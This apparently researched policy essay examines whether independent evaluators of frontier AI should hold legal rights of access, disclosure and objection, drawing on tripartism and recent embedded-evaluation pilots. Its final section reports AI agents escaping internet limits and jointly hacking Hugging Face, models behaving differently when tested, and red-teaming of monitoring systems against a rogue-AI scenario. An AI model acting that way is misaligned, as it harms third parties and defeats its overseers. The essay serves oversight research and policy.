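# Formal standing for independent public-interest evaluators in frontier AI oversight

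## What would formal standing mean, and who would hold it?

Frontier AI oversight is the work of checking the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the companies that build them, for dangers to the public. The companies do much of this checking themselves. Governments do some, and a small group of outside organisations also does some, mostly at a company's invitation and on its terms. Formal standing would give some of those organisations rights in the oversight process that neither a developer nor a regulator could withdraw at will. People disagree about whether they should have such rights, and the debate is hard to follow without definitions because people in the field use several of the main words loosely.

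### Developers, tests and testers

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws the boundary at models no more than a year behind the state of the art, so a company can drop out of the group if it stops improving its models. The paper also counts companies that significantly extend what an existing frontier model can do.

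An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. Red teaming is a kind of evaluation in which testers attack the system to draw out harmful behaviour or find weaknesses. An audit compares a developer's systems, practices or claims with a stated standard. Suppose a company has promised to hold back any model that can write working cyberattacks until certain safeguards are ready. An evaluation would test whether the model can write them, and an audit would check whether the company kept its promise.

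Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, warns that people often use these words interchangeably, and that even "red teaming" can refer to two different tasks. A search for unforeseen harms needs a broad mix of testers with few constraints, while a check on one particular safeguard may need a few specialists and a fixed protocol. This ambiguity matters when a law grants rights, because access "for an audit" could mean reading documents, running tests on the model, or both.

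A third-party evaluator belongs to neither the developer nor the government. Some are hired auditors, whom the developer selects and pays. Others are public-interest evaluators: non-profits, academic groups and civil society auditors whose stated duty is to the public. The two categories can overlap. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, says third parties can provide extra expertise or extra staff during intensive testing, and a non-profit in that role works much as a contractor would. An evaluator can also be paid and still be independent. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar evaluators from accepting payment that depends on their findings, but not from accepting a flat fee. It would also bar them from having other significant business with the developer and from being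 under its ownership or governance.

The highest degree of independence on Bogen's scale requires that nobody constrain the scope of the inquiry or how the assessor describes its findings. An evaluator with no financial conflicts of interest still falls short if the developer chooses what it may look at.

The organisations that come up most often include METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and also works with SecureBio and with Accenture, a commercial consultancy. Apollo Research studies whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a four-month placement of six staff inside OpenAI. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier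 AI development?* reported Transluce's finding that models behave slightly differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. University groups also test models. Brundage and colleagues note that most third-party work of any kind still relies on public information and public products. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit with offices in Washington and Brussels, studies how outsiders ought to assess AI. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) cautions that it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. That difficulty applies to every group listed here, and a right to run tests would not remove it.

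Government testing bodies are a separate category because they answer to ministers or a president, and being part of the state neither guarantees them access to models nor protects them from political pressure. Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of a government department, tests models before release, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI staff were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported that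 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

### What kind of right?

People say an evaluator "has a right" to test a model both when the company has chosen to give it access and when a statute obliges the company to do so. In the 1910s, the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld separated the different legal positions that the word "right" covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* lists four, each with a counterpart held by the other party.

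| The evaluator has | The developer has | In AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| A privilege (a permission) | No claim that the evaluator should refrain | The evaluator may test the model while the invitation lasts |
| A claim | A duty to honour it | The developer must open the model to the evaluator |
| A power | A liability: the evaluator's act can change its duties | A formal objection obliges the developer to reply |
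| An immunity | A disability: it cannot change the evaluator's legal position | The developer cannot make the evaluator liable for good-faith research |

A privilege alone is weak. It means only that the evaluator does no wrong by testing, and the developer remains free to refuse access. Much of what developers have promised in their safety frameworks gives evaluators no more than this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as committing to external evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI as committing to it "when available and feasible". No evaluator could hold a company to such wording. A firmer public pledge may not help much either. OpenAI's chief executive promised evaluators employee-level access in September 2026, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the agreements the company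 signed in November fall short of that promise.

A signed contract is better than a permission, because it creates real claims for as long as it runs, and one side cannot rewrite it alone. But the developer remains free to refuse the next contract, or to offer it to someone else. This is why formal standing, in Hohfeld's terms, always has an immunity in it somewhere. The evaluator holds some claim or power, and the developer and the regulator lack the power to take it away when they please. (A legislature could still repeal the law that created it.)

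Three rights are in dispute, and they differ in legal form. An access guarantee is a claim, or enforceable right, to examine specified models, records, systems or staff. A disclosure entitlement is a right to receive information, or to publish findings, without the developer's consent. The right to receive information is a claim, while the right to publish is a privilege, which is of little use without immunity from suit. An objection power is a legal power to put somebody under a duty to respond or act by lodging a concern. Without that duty, the developer is free to ignore the concern.

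### Access to what?

An access guarantee also has to specify how deep the access goes. The usual terms come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs to a model and study its outputs, as any customer can. Grey-box access varies in extent, but adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the activity of its artificial neurons or the probabilities from which it picks its output. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers set by training), and lets the evaluator train it further. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which is information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

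These levels tend to correspond to the relationship between the evaluator and the company. The NTIA, a US government agency, has distinguished black-box audits, which outsiders conduct without the company's help, from white-box audits, which depend on its cooperation. An uninvited researcher can already use the public product and so mainly needs an immunity, while someone who wants to see the weights needs a claim.

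An embedded assessment goes further than any of these by giving outsiders employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while they work in its offices. Charnock and colleagues favour it because some risks depend on how a company runs and supervises its models internally, which testers cannot see through a public interface.

### One test, several kinds of right

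In a hypothetical case, a non-profit wants to know whether an unreleased model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. The finished product would refuse such requests, which would hide the ability, so the evaluator needs a version with most safeguards removed, along with the model's reasoning traces. It expects the work to take ten days, but on the third day the early results look bad, and the developer ends the session.

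Suppose a developer stops an evaluator's ten-day test after three days. If the evaluator was there by invitation, it has no recourse, because the developer has only withdrawn a permission and has wronged nobody. Depending on what the evaluator signed, it may not even be free to reveal that the test stopped early. A contract for ten days would let it insist on the other seven, but would give it no right to test the next model.

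Under an access guarantee, the same refusal breaches a duty. The evaluator can take it to whichever body enforces the guarantee, and that body can order the developer to restore access. The weakness is that this may take too long. If the order takes three months and the launch is in two weeks, the evaluator can't resume testing until the model is already in public use. An access guarantee alone also doesn't cover publication, so the evaluator might complete all ten days and still have to keep the results private.

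Under a disclosure entitlement, by contrast, the developer may refuse further access, but the evaluator can publish its three days of results and report that the test was cut short. If the entitlement extends to receiving information, the evaluator can also demand the developer's own test records on the same question. Those records may be nearly as good as the missing week of testing, or they may rest on weak tests that an outsider would have done differently.

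An objection power lets the evaluator file a concern with the regulator, and the filing creates obligations for others. In a mild version, the developer must answer in writing within a fixed time, and in a strong one, it must delay the release until the regulator rules. The developer can still reject the concern, but it has to give reasons to somebody entitled to hear them. However, the evaluator would have only three days of data to support its objection.

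An immunity matters most after launch, when the evaluator can repeat some of its tests on the public product without asking permission. A law or promise that defeats lawsuits over good-faith testing is called a safe harbor. Some safe harbors also stop the developer from closing the researcher's account, because an evaluator protected from lawsuits might still be unable to log in. An immunity does not give the evaluator access to the version of the model with the safeguards removed.

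Each right leaves a gap that another would fill, and a law that granted only one might disappoint its supporters. The developer's refusal may also have been justified, since the test might have exposed customers' data or put the model at risk of theft. Charnock and colleagues suggest a contractual compromise in which developers grant any further access an evaluator requests unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they then disclose to the evaluator. A statutory guarantee would need a similar rule, but someone other than the developer would judge whether the reason was good enough.

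### Regulators, courts and the holder of the right

A party has standing in a regulatory process when the agency in charge must receive its evidence, hear from it, or answer its objections. Lawyers also use "standing" in a narrower sense, to mean a party's entitlement to bring a case before a court. This standing to sue often depends on whether the party itself has been injured, and an evaluator worried about the general public may not have been. A party can have either kind of standing without the other. A legislature could require an agency to answer evaluators' objections without letting them sue if the agency ignored them. An evaluator with a contract can sue a developer for breaking it, even if the evaluator has no standing in any regulator's proceedings.

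It also matters to whom a duty is owed. Charnock and colleagues cite the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, and an Illinois law that requires large developers to retain an outside auditor every year. Such rules put a duty on the developer but do not by themselves give METR, or a university laboratory, a right to do the work. A country could require outside evaluation of every frontier model and still leave every evaluator dependent on an invitation.

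If a law gave evaluators a right of access to developers' systems, they would be slightly unusual right-holders. On one leading theory, rights protect the interests of their holders, but nobody proposes giving evaluators access for their own good. The rival theory, that a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty, fits better. But whoever controls a duty can usually waive it, as a creditor can forgive a debt. An evaluator could therefore decline to use its access in the hope of keeping a developer's goodwill, and the public would be worse off. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring evaluators to use their access. The position would then resemble a public office more than a right, and the state would have stronger grounds for deciding who fills it.

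## Why give outsiders rights instead of leaving oversight to regulators?

The state already has a regulator to check companies, so anyone who wants outsiders to hold rights as well has to explain what the regulator would get wrong without them. The most developed explanation is in Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), a book about business regulation in general.

Ian Ayres, an American law professor, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, observed that regulators often do better by cooperating with firms than by punishing every breach, but that the conditions that support cooperation also encourage capture. An inspector who trusts a firm can overlook technicalities and let it spend its money on whatever reduces harm. Both trust and the risk of capture grow when the same few people deal with each other for years. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a study of 96 Australian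 agencies, which found that agencies prosecuted less when they oversaw a few companies in a single industry, kept the same inspectors in contact with the same firms, and recruited from the industry. Those findings fit healthy cooperation and capture equally well. A frontier AI regulator would also oversee a handful of developers and would probably have to hire some of its experts from them.

The usual defences against capture are rotating inspectors and limiting their discretion, but both make cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep the discretion and the long relationships, and guard against abuse in another way.

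### What the outsiders would get

Their solution, which they called tripartism, makes a public-interest group the third party to regulation. The group would receive all the information the regulator has and take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm. It would also have the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute, so it could go to court itself if the regulator did nothing. This last right is stronger than most objection powers.

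The book's simplest example is workplace safety. An elected union representative would accompany the government inspector, attend the closing meeting with management, and receive the inspection report. If the inspector declined to act on a dangerous machine, the representative could bring the case. The book reports that most Australian states had recently reformed their safety laws along these lines.

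The group can have private interests of its own. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the state to pick whichever group could best argue for the public interest behind a particular law, and they suggested an association of car rental firms might do this well for laws on car quality. They also thought legal rights alone would do little for a group without money or expertise, so they wanted the state to pay for technical and legal help.

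### How cooperation turns into capture

The argument is based on a game from the political scientist John Scholz. A firm that emits sulphur can cooperate by looking for effective ways to cut pollution, or it can evade the rules. The regulator can be flexible about technical breaches or enforce every rule to the letter. The table shows the sulphur removed each year and the firm's total cost, including penalties.

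| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons removed; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3 million |

If the firm and the regulator meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the regulator removes 25 more tons of sulphur by being strict, whatever the other does. So the firm evades and the regulator is strict, which removes 75 tons at a cost of $3 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would have preferred to cooperate, which would have removed more sulphur for less money.

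The regulator and the firm can avoid this outcome if they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the regulator is flexible after a year in which the firm cooperated and strict after a year in which it evaded, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. A firm that evades once saves $1 million, but if it then returns to cooperating, it pays $4 million the next year instead of $2 million. Evasion is worthwhile only if the firm values next year's money at less than half of this year's.

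This only works if the regulator is willing to retaliate, and capture removes that willingness. Ayres and Braithwaite treat capture as a kind of sympathy, in which the regulator starts to weigh the firm's costs alongside the public's gains. Suppose that removing 25 tons is worth $1 million to the public. In either row of the table, switching from flexible to strict enforcement removes 25 more tons and costs the firm another $2 million. A regulator that cares only about pollution will switch when the firm evades, but one that gives the firm's costs more than a third of the weight in its decision will not, because the extra cost then outweighs the benefit of removing more sulphur. The firm can then evade every year and pay $1 million, while the public gets half the clean-up that cooperation would have brought.

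Some capture is useful. The same sympathy stops a regulator from harassing a firm that is cooperating, and it can bring the two back to cooperation after they have become hostile. Ayres and Braithwaite call this efficient capture and want to keep it. But in the example above, a regulator sympathetic enough to spare a cooperative firm will also spare an evasive one, so the firm will choose to evade.

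### What a third player changes

A public-interest group with the right to sue can act against an evasive firm when the regulator won't. If the group wins in court, the firm faces strict enforcement and pays $3 million. To evade safely, the firm therefore has to win over the group as well as the regulator. Evasion saves the firm $1 million a year compared with cooperation. If winning over each overseer costs $600,000 a year, it is worth winning over a lone regulator, but winning over a regulator and a group costs $1.2 million, so the firm would do better to comply. Each additional group adds to that cost without increasing the savings from evasion. Some campaigners may also be impossible to buy off, and the book gives the American consumer advocate Ralph Nader as an example.

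A public-interest group with standing might seldom need to sue. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that a regulator could truthfully tell a firm that the group will act if the regulator does not. The regulator can then impose a penalty without damaging its relationship with the firm.

However, the game leaves out a good deal, as the paper acknowledges. It assumes that everyone can see how much pollution there is and that the regulator is as powerful as the firm. Frontier AI has no measure as clear as tons of sulphur. Reliable evaluations are hard to build, as CDT cautioned, so a group could honestly mistake a careful developer for a careless one, or the reverse. In the game, such mistakes weaken a firm's incentive to cooperate, because it may be punished even if it cooperates and may escape punishment if it evades.

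### Zealots, unelected groups and the guardians' guardians

The same power that deters capture could also destroy useful cooperation. Any single group can take a cooperative firm to court, so each additional group makes capture harder but also makes an unjustified lawsuit more likely. Campaigners may even have reason to prefer a fight, since a group that relies on conflict for support can lose donors when it becomes conciliatory.

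Ayres and Braithwaite reply that exclusion makes groups zealous. A group that cannot see whether a firm is cooperating does best, in the game, to be strict all the time. If it has full information and a part in the negotiations, it can attack only the firms that deserve it and show its members real results instead of symbolic victories. A zealous group would also have to persuade a judge against the evidence of both the firm and the regulator.

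The evidence they had was mixed. Scholz's 1991 study of 34 American states linked greater worker involvement to less effective safety enforcement. Scholz measured involvement by counting complaints. They answered that poor enforcement might have prompted the complaints, and that filing a complaint is very different from having a seat. Other research suggested that workers' weakness was the more common problem. Rees's 1988 study of joint safety committees on American construction sites found that workers and managers settled most problems by agreement, but that managers sometimes dictated the outcome of serious disputes.

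The reply about exclusion is plausible for a group that wants a law to work. It is less convincing for a group that thinks companies should not build frontier models at all, because no amount of compliance would satisfy it. The book accepts that some groups will hold to a principle whatever the consequences.

Critics can also ask whom the group represents. Part of the answer is that it acts as a counterweight. The firm will press for less than the law requires, and a group that presses for more should pull the result back towards the law. Ayres and Braithwaite reckon that a group as powerful as the firm would make matters worse only if its demands were more than twice as far above the legal standard as the firm's were below it. This assumes a settled legal standard, but people are still arguing about what the standard for frontier AI should be. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed tripartism for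 enforcing existing laws, and thought that a single group would be too narrow a basis for writing new ones.

If a regulator needs a watchdog because firms can capture it, the watchdog seems to need one too, and so on without end. Ayres and Braithwaite try to stop this regress by making the watchdog group's position open to challenge. They borrow the idea from economics, where a company with no competitors may still keep its prices low if a rival could easily enter the market. Similarly, a group that became too lenient with firms would risk losing its seat to another group, and its leaders would risk losing their jobs to other members. The state should therefore empower only democratic groups and be ready to replace one whose support is falling.

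This does not require constant public attention. One of the two had headed Australia's federation of consumer organisations, which placed representatives on many government committees. Few people read the reports these representatives had to write, but enough did that members occasionally removed a representative.

The arrangement would be harder to reproduce in AI. It requires that members of many rival groups can learn what the regulator and the firm have agreed, but some findings about a dangerous model are too sensitive to circulate. It also requires rivals who could take over, and few organisations can test a frontier model. A trade union's members can vote out its leaders, but a testing laboratory usually has a board and funders. An evaluator that the state chose for its popular support might be unable to interpret a test result, and nobody outside could vote out one chosen for its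 skill. Any scheme of this kind therefore faces a serious question about whether evaluators are themselves open to capture.

*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critical review of the book, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underrate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that their reforms are unlikely to serve the general welfare. The evidence has not settled the dispute. Ayres and Braithwaite described their case as purely theoretical and asked for trials. Van der Heijden (2020), in *Responsive regulation in practice*, searched more than a thousand articles for evidence on the book's proposals and found 24 cases that researchers had observed directly, only two of which involved tripartism. The book's methods did better than the alternatives in eight of the 24 cases and worse in six. In the other ten, the results depended heavily on how officials applied the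 methods or showed no clear difference. Braithwaite's later online summary, *Responsive regulation*, says without qualification that money will capture and corrupt regulation unless a third party takes part, which is a stronger claim than the evidence on tripartism supports.

### Is capture a real risk in AI policy?

The case for tripartism rests mostly on the risk that AI regulators will be captured. The most direct evidence on that risk comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which draws on 17 interviews held in early 2024 with experts from government, research and civil society. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They counted industry influence as capture only if it had produced a policy against the public interest. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had reached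 that point, though many were uneasy about how much influence industry had.

The interviewees mainly feared weak regulation, or none. The common suspicion that large companies want strict rules to keep out competitors came up in only three of the 17 interviews. The most frequently mentioned channel of influence was agenda-setting, which came up in 15. It includes persuading officials that regulation would let China win, or that a company's voluntary safety policy is the natural template for a law. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academia in ten, and withholding or selectively releasing information in nine. According to a count that Wei and colleagues cite, industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

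The study's sample was small and not random, and nobody was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the European Union. The study is therefore good evidence of pressure on policymakers and weaker evidence that the pressure succeeded.

It also suggests that tripartism would miss some of the problem. Agenda-setting happens before there is a law to enforce, so industry might already have shaped the standard by the time a group gained the right to sue. Wei and colleagues recommend involving civil society before legislators draft anything, along with independent funding and more technical expertise in government, but they warn that wider consultation can slow policy down. Withheld information is also a problem, because a group that can read the regulator's files learns only what the regulator knows. That may be very little where the regulator depends on companies'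 goodwill, as Britain's AI Security Institute does, so the group would need its own guarantee of access.

In 2026 the Trump administration announced plans to test frontier models before their release. But *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight*, published that May by the research institute Data & Society, objected that a proposed working group on oversight reportedly included only government and industry, and left out independent researchers, labour representatives, consumer advocates and state regulators. A committee's membership does not prove capture, but this would have been the kind of two-sided arrangement that worried Ayres and Braithwaite.

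By August, however, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was describing an administration that regularly blocked frontier releases on unspecified criteria. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) presents this as a reason to put clear rules into statute. Blocking releases does not suggest that industry has captured the government, but a regulator's judgement can go wrong in other ways. If the government gives no criteria, outsiders can't tell whether it is being too strict, too lenient, or merely hard on companies it dislikes. A group entitled to the regulator's information could help to expose such problems.

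### A stronger regulator

ARI itself proposes building up the regulator. Its blueprint applies to developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A standing team of government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would test their models and inspect their safety practices from the start. The examiners would check whether a developer follows its published safety framework and whether that framework meets federal minimum standards.

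Private verifiers could later help check compliance, once the government had certified that enough capable ones existed. In the final phase, each developer would have two verifiers for each area of risk, one it chose and one the government assigned. But ARI would never let verifiers decide whether a framework was adequate, and only the government could impose binding consequences. It could halt a model's development or release in an emergency, though the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

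This model has clear advantages over tripartism. The people who make binding decisions work for an elected government, a developer knows whom it has to satisfy, and fewer people handle dangerous or commercially valuable information. It also invests in the regulator first, which many outsiders would agree is needed, because a right to see the regulator's files is much more useful when the regulator has examiners inside the companies.

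The blueprint's defences against capture include regular rotation of examiners and limits on moving between the regulator and the companies. Ayres and Braithwaite thought these conventional remedies would damage cooperation. The damage may be worse with frontier models, since an examiner might need months to understand one company's systems and would then have to move on. The blueprint would protect whistleblowers and make safety frameworks and test results for released models public, but developers' quarterly reports on automating their own research would stay largely confidential. If the regulator ignored a warning in one of these reports, no outside group would have a right to know about it or to take the matter to court.

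ARI also acknowledges that the government probably could not keep up continuous examinations as developers and risks multiply, and it would fill the gap with accredited contractors. For countries with weak states, Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, proposed that non-governmental organisations take on part of the regulatory work, and that fees for successful private prosecutions could give outsiders a reason to bring cases. That would relieve a shortage of examiners, but it would also reward the litigiousness that critics of tripartism fear.

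### Licensed private overseers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that traditional regulation is unlikely to adapt fast enough to AI, and that a single government regulator is a poor choice for both practical and political reasons. Ball proposes that the government license several private bodies to oversee developers. A developer could choose to join, and an overseer would then check that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would gain protection from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. Several American bills for independent verification organizations follow a similar idea.

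The scheme is appealing because nobody yet knows the best way to oversee frontier AI. Competing overseers could try different technical standards and methods of checking, so legislators would not have to choose one in advance. Because the scheme is voluntary, it would also have to prove more attractive than the existing system. The danger is that developers would favour the most lenient overseer. Ball anticipates this race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it, with the government supervising the overseers.

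Ball, like Ayres and Braithwaite, relies on competition between overseers, but the overseers would compete for different things. In tripartism, a group keeps its seat by satisfying the people whose interests it defends, so it risks losing the seat if it goes easy on the firm. In Ball's scheme, overseers need developers to sign up, which gives them a commercial reason to be lenient that the safeguards have to counteract. A non-profit could presumably apply for a licence, but a developer could choose another overseer. People harmed by misuse would also lose a possible claim against the developer. ARI rejects that arrangement and insists that passing an examination should never give a developer immunity.

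Tripartism and ARI's blueprint are easier to combine. Congress could create the examiners and let a public-interest group see their findings and go to court when the examiners overlook a breach. Congress would then have to decide how much confidential material the group could see, and whether the group could tell its own members enough for them to judge its work.

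## What access do outside evaluators have now, and what has it shown?

Outsiders already evaluate frontier models, nearly always because a developer has agreed to give them access. The oldest arrangement is a short test of a new model before its release. In 2026, two developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and both have since promised to do more of this.

### Tests before release

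In a typical pre-release test, the developer gives an outside group access to the model through an interface, and the group sets the model its own tasks and studies the results. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, released in 2023. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of deception, offensive hacking and the planning of laboratory work, among other things. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the British and American government institutes as outside testers of its o3 model. OpenAI gave the testers early versions of o3 as well as the final launch candidates.

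This kind of testing continues. In June 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July assessment that tested the same model for strategic deception and sabotage and compared it with its pre-release versions and other recent OpenAI models.

Developers give their own account of this work in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Outsiders sometimes rerun a developer's tests or assess whether the results support its safety claims. They may also use their own methods, including attempts to get past the safeguards, or supply knowledge the company lacks, for instance in biosecurity. In each case the developer decides when to bring them in and how much they may examine. It gives them only the information they need, which protects training data and model weights.

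The Forum's members have reasons to be cautious. Few outside groups can do the work rigorously and securely, the quality of their methods varies, and their results are hard to compare without technical standards. Rerunning a full set of tests also takes a lot of time and computing power. A legal right of access would not solve any of these problems. But the Forum also suggests deeper outside testing for models close to a danger threshold, and the developer's own staff usually judge how close a model is.

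Pre-release testing also comes late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before launch. By then the company may have been using the model internally for some time, and the model could already have done harm there. These tests also miss weaknesses in the company's procedures, such as monitoring that does not cover every use of the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo would itself do the embedded work it recommends, but Charnock and colleagues, mostly academics and policy researchers, make much the same case.

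Early in 2026 METR tried a form of evaluation between an interface test and a placement inside a company. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and private information about how it used and monitored AI internally. The participants were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to the podcast host Robert Wiblin. He describes the project as the first systematic study of what newly trained models could get away with inside the companies that built them.

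The project assessed whole companies instead of single models, and METR designed it to be repeated regularly, so it did not depend on a launch date. However, METR relied heavily on what the companies chose to share about their internal practices, and the companies approved which non-public details it could disclose.

### Three weeks at Anthropic, six days at OpenAI

The first embedded assessment took place at Anthropic and ended in March 2026. David Rein, a METR staff member, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and contain its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision). Wiblin reports that Rein was asked to imagine being an evil version of Claude, Anthropic's model, and to look for a way to set up a rogue AI operation inside the company without being caught.

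Anthropic gave METR's evaluator, Rein, substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available to answer questions. METR (2026) found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had fixed by the time METR published its account. None seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model. The work also produced recorded examples of covert attacks and a small set of test problems.

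This is good evidence that an outsider can quickly find weaknesses that a company's own staff have missed. It is much weaker evidence that the systems are now sound. One person examined only some of them for three weeks, so other weaknesses could easily remain, both in the systems Rein attacked and in the rest.

The second assessment followed a break-in by OpenAI's models during internal testing. The models got around the limits on their internet access and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July and August 2026, two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the models had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated among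 themselves.

Charnock and colleagues note that they could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The three investigators also had far too much material to read in six days, so they delegated a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The lack of access to the model was probably the most serious limit on what they could conclude. Records can show what an agent did and what reasoning it wrote down, but to find out why it acted as it did, an investigator would want to put the model in a similar situation, change one detail at a time, and see whether it does the same thing.

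The two exercises had different purposes, and neither was a general inspection. METR tested defences at Anthropic before anything had gone badly wrong. The outsiders at OpenAI studied a single incident after it had damaged another company.

Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported in October that OpenAI had fired safety staff who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their firings, and OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement. This does not establish that anyone was fired for helping outsiders, but embedded evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look and can do little to help an employee who gets into trouble.

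### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He considered them essential for verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices, and promised an ongoing arrangement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September, promising independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

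Neither "embedded" nor "employee-like" has a fixed meaning, since employees of the same company can have very different levels of access. Charnock and colleagues suggest a reasonable benchmark, which is to give evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior researchers on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

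Anthropic's outside evaluators include the nonprofits SecureBio and METR, whose team has employee-like access, and Faculty, a commercial AI company owned by Accenture. In November, a METR report on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development drew wide attention. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) linked the report to fears that leading companies were getting close to AI that could build more powerful AI by itself, and to calls for new regulation. Outside findings can evidently affect public debate even when nobody has a duty to act on them.

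### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their agreed work varies considerably.

Apollo's six-person, four-month placement is the most ambitious. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had set out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence, and the pilot would test them at OpenAI:

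1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have never attempted subversion during the company's internal use of them.
4. The company would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

For the first stage, OpenAI said it would provide selected models, saved versions from different points in training, relevant training data and test results, and records from its monitoring systems. It also promised computing power and conversations with its researchers.

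METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says METR can set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on a separate assessment of the monitors.

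Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, along with their raw chains of thought and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI had to approve the individual staff members. Transluce can ask for more access during the review, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

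Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. The work is mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's staff, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it is not the same as checking the company on the public's behalf.

### Is this employee-like access?

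Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

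Restrictions like these especially hinder an evaluator that doesn't yet know what it is looking for. Requesting documents works well when someone already knows they exist. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and the most useful employee may be someone nobody thought to list.

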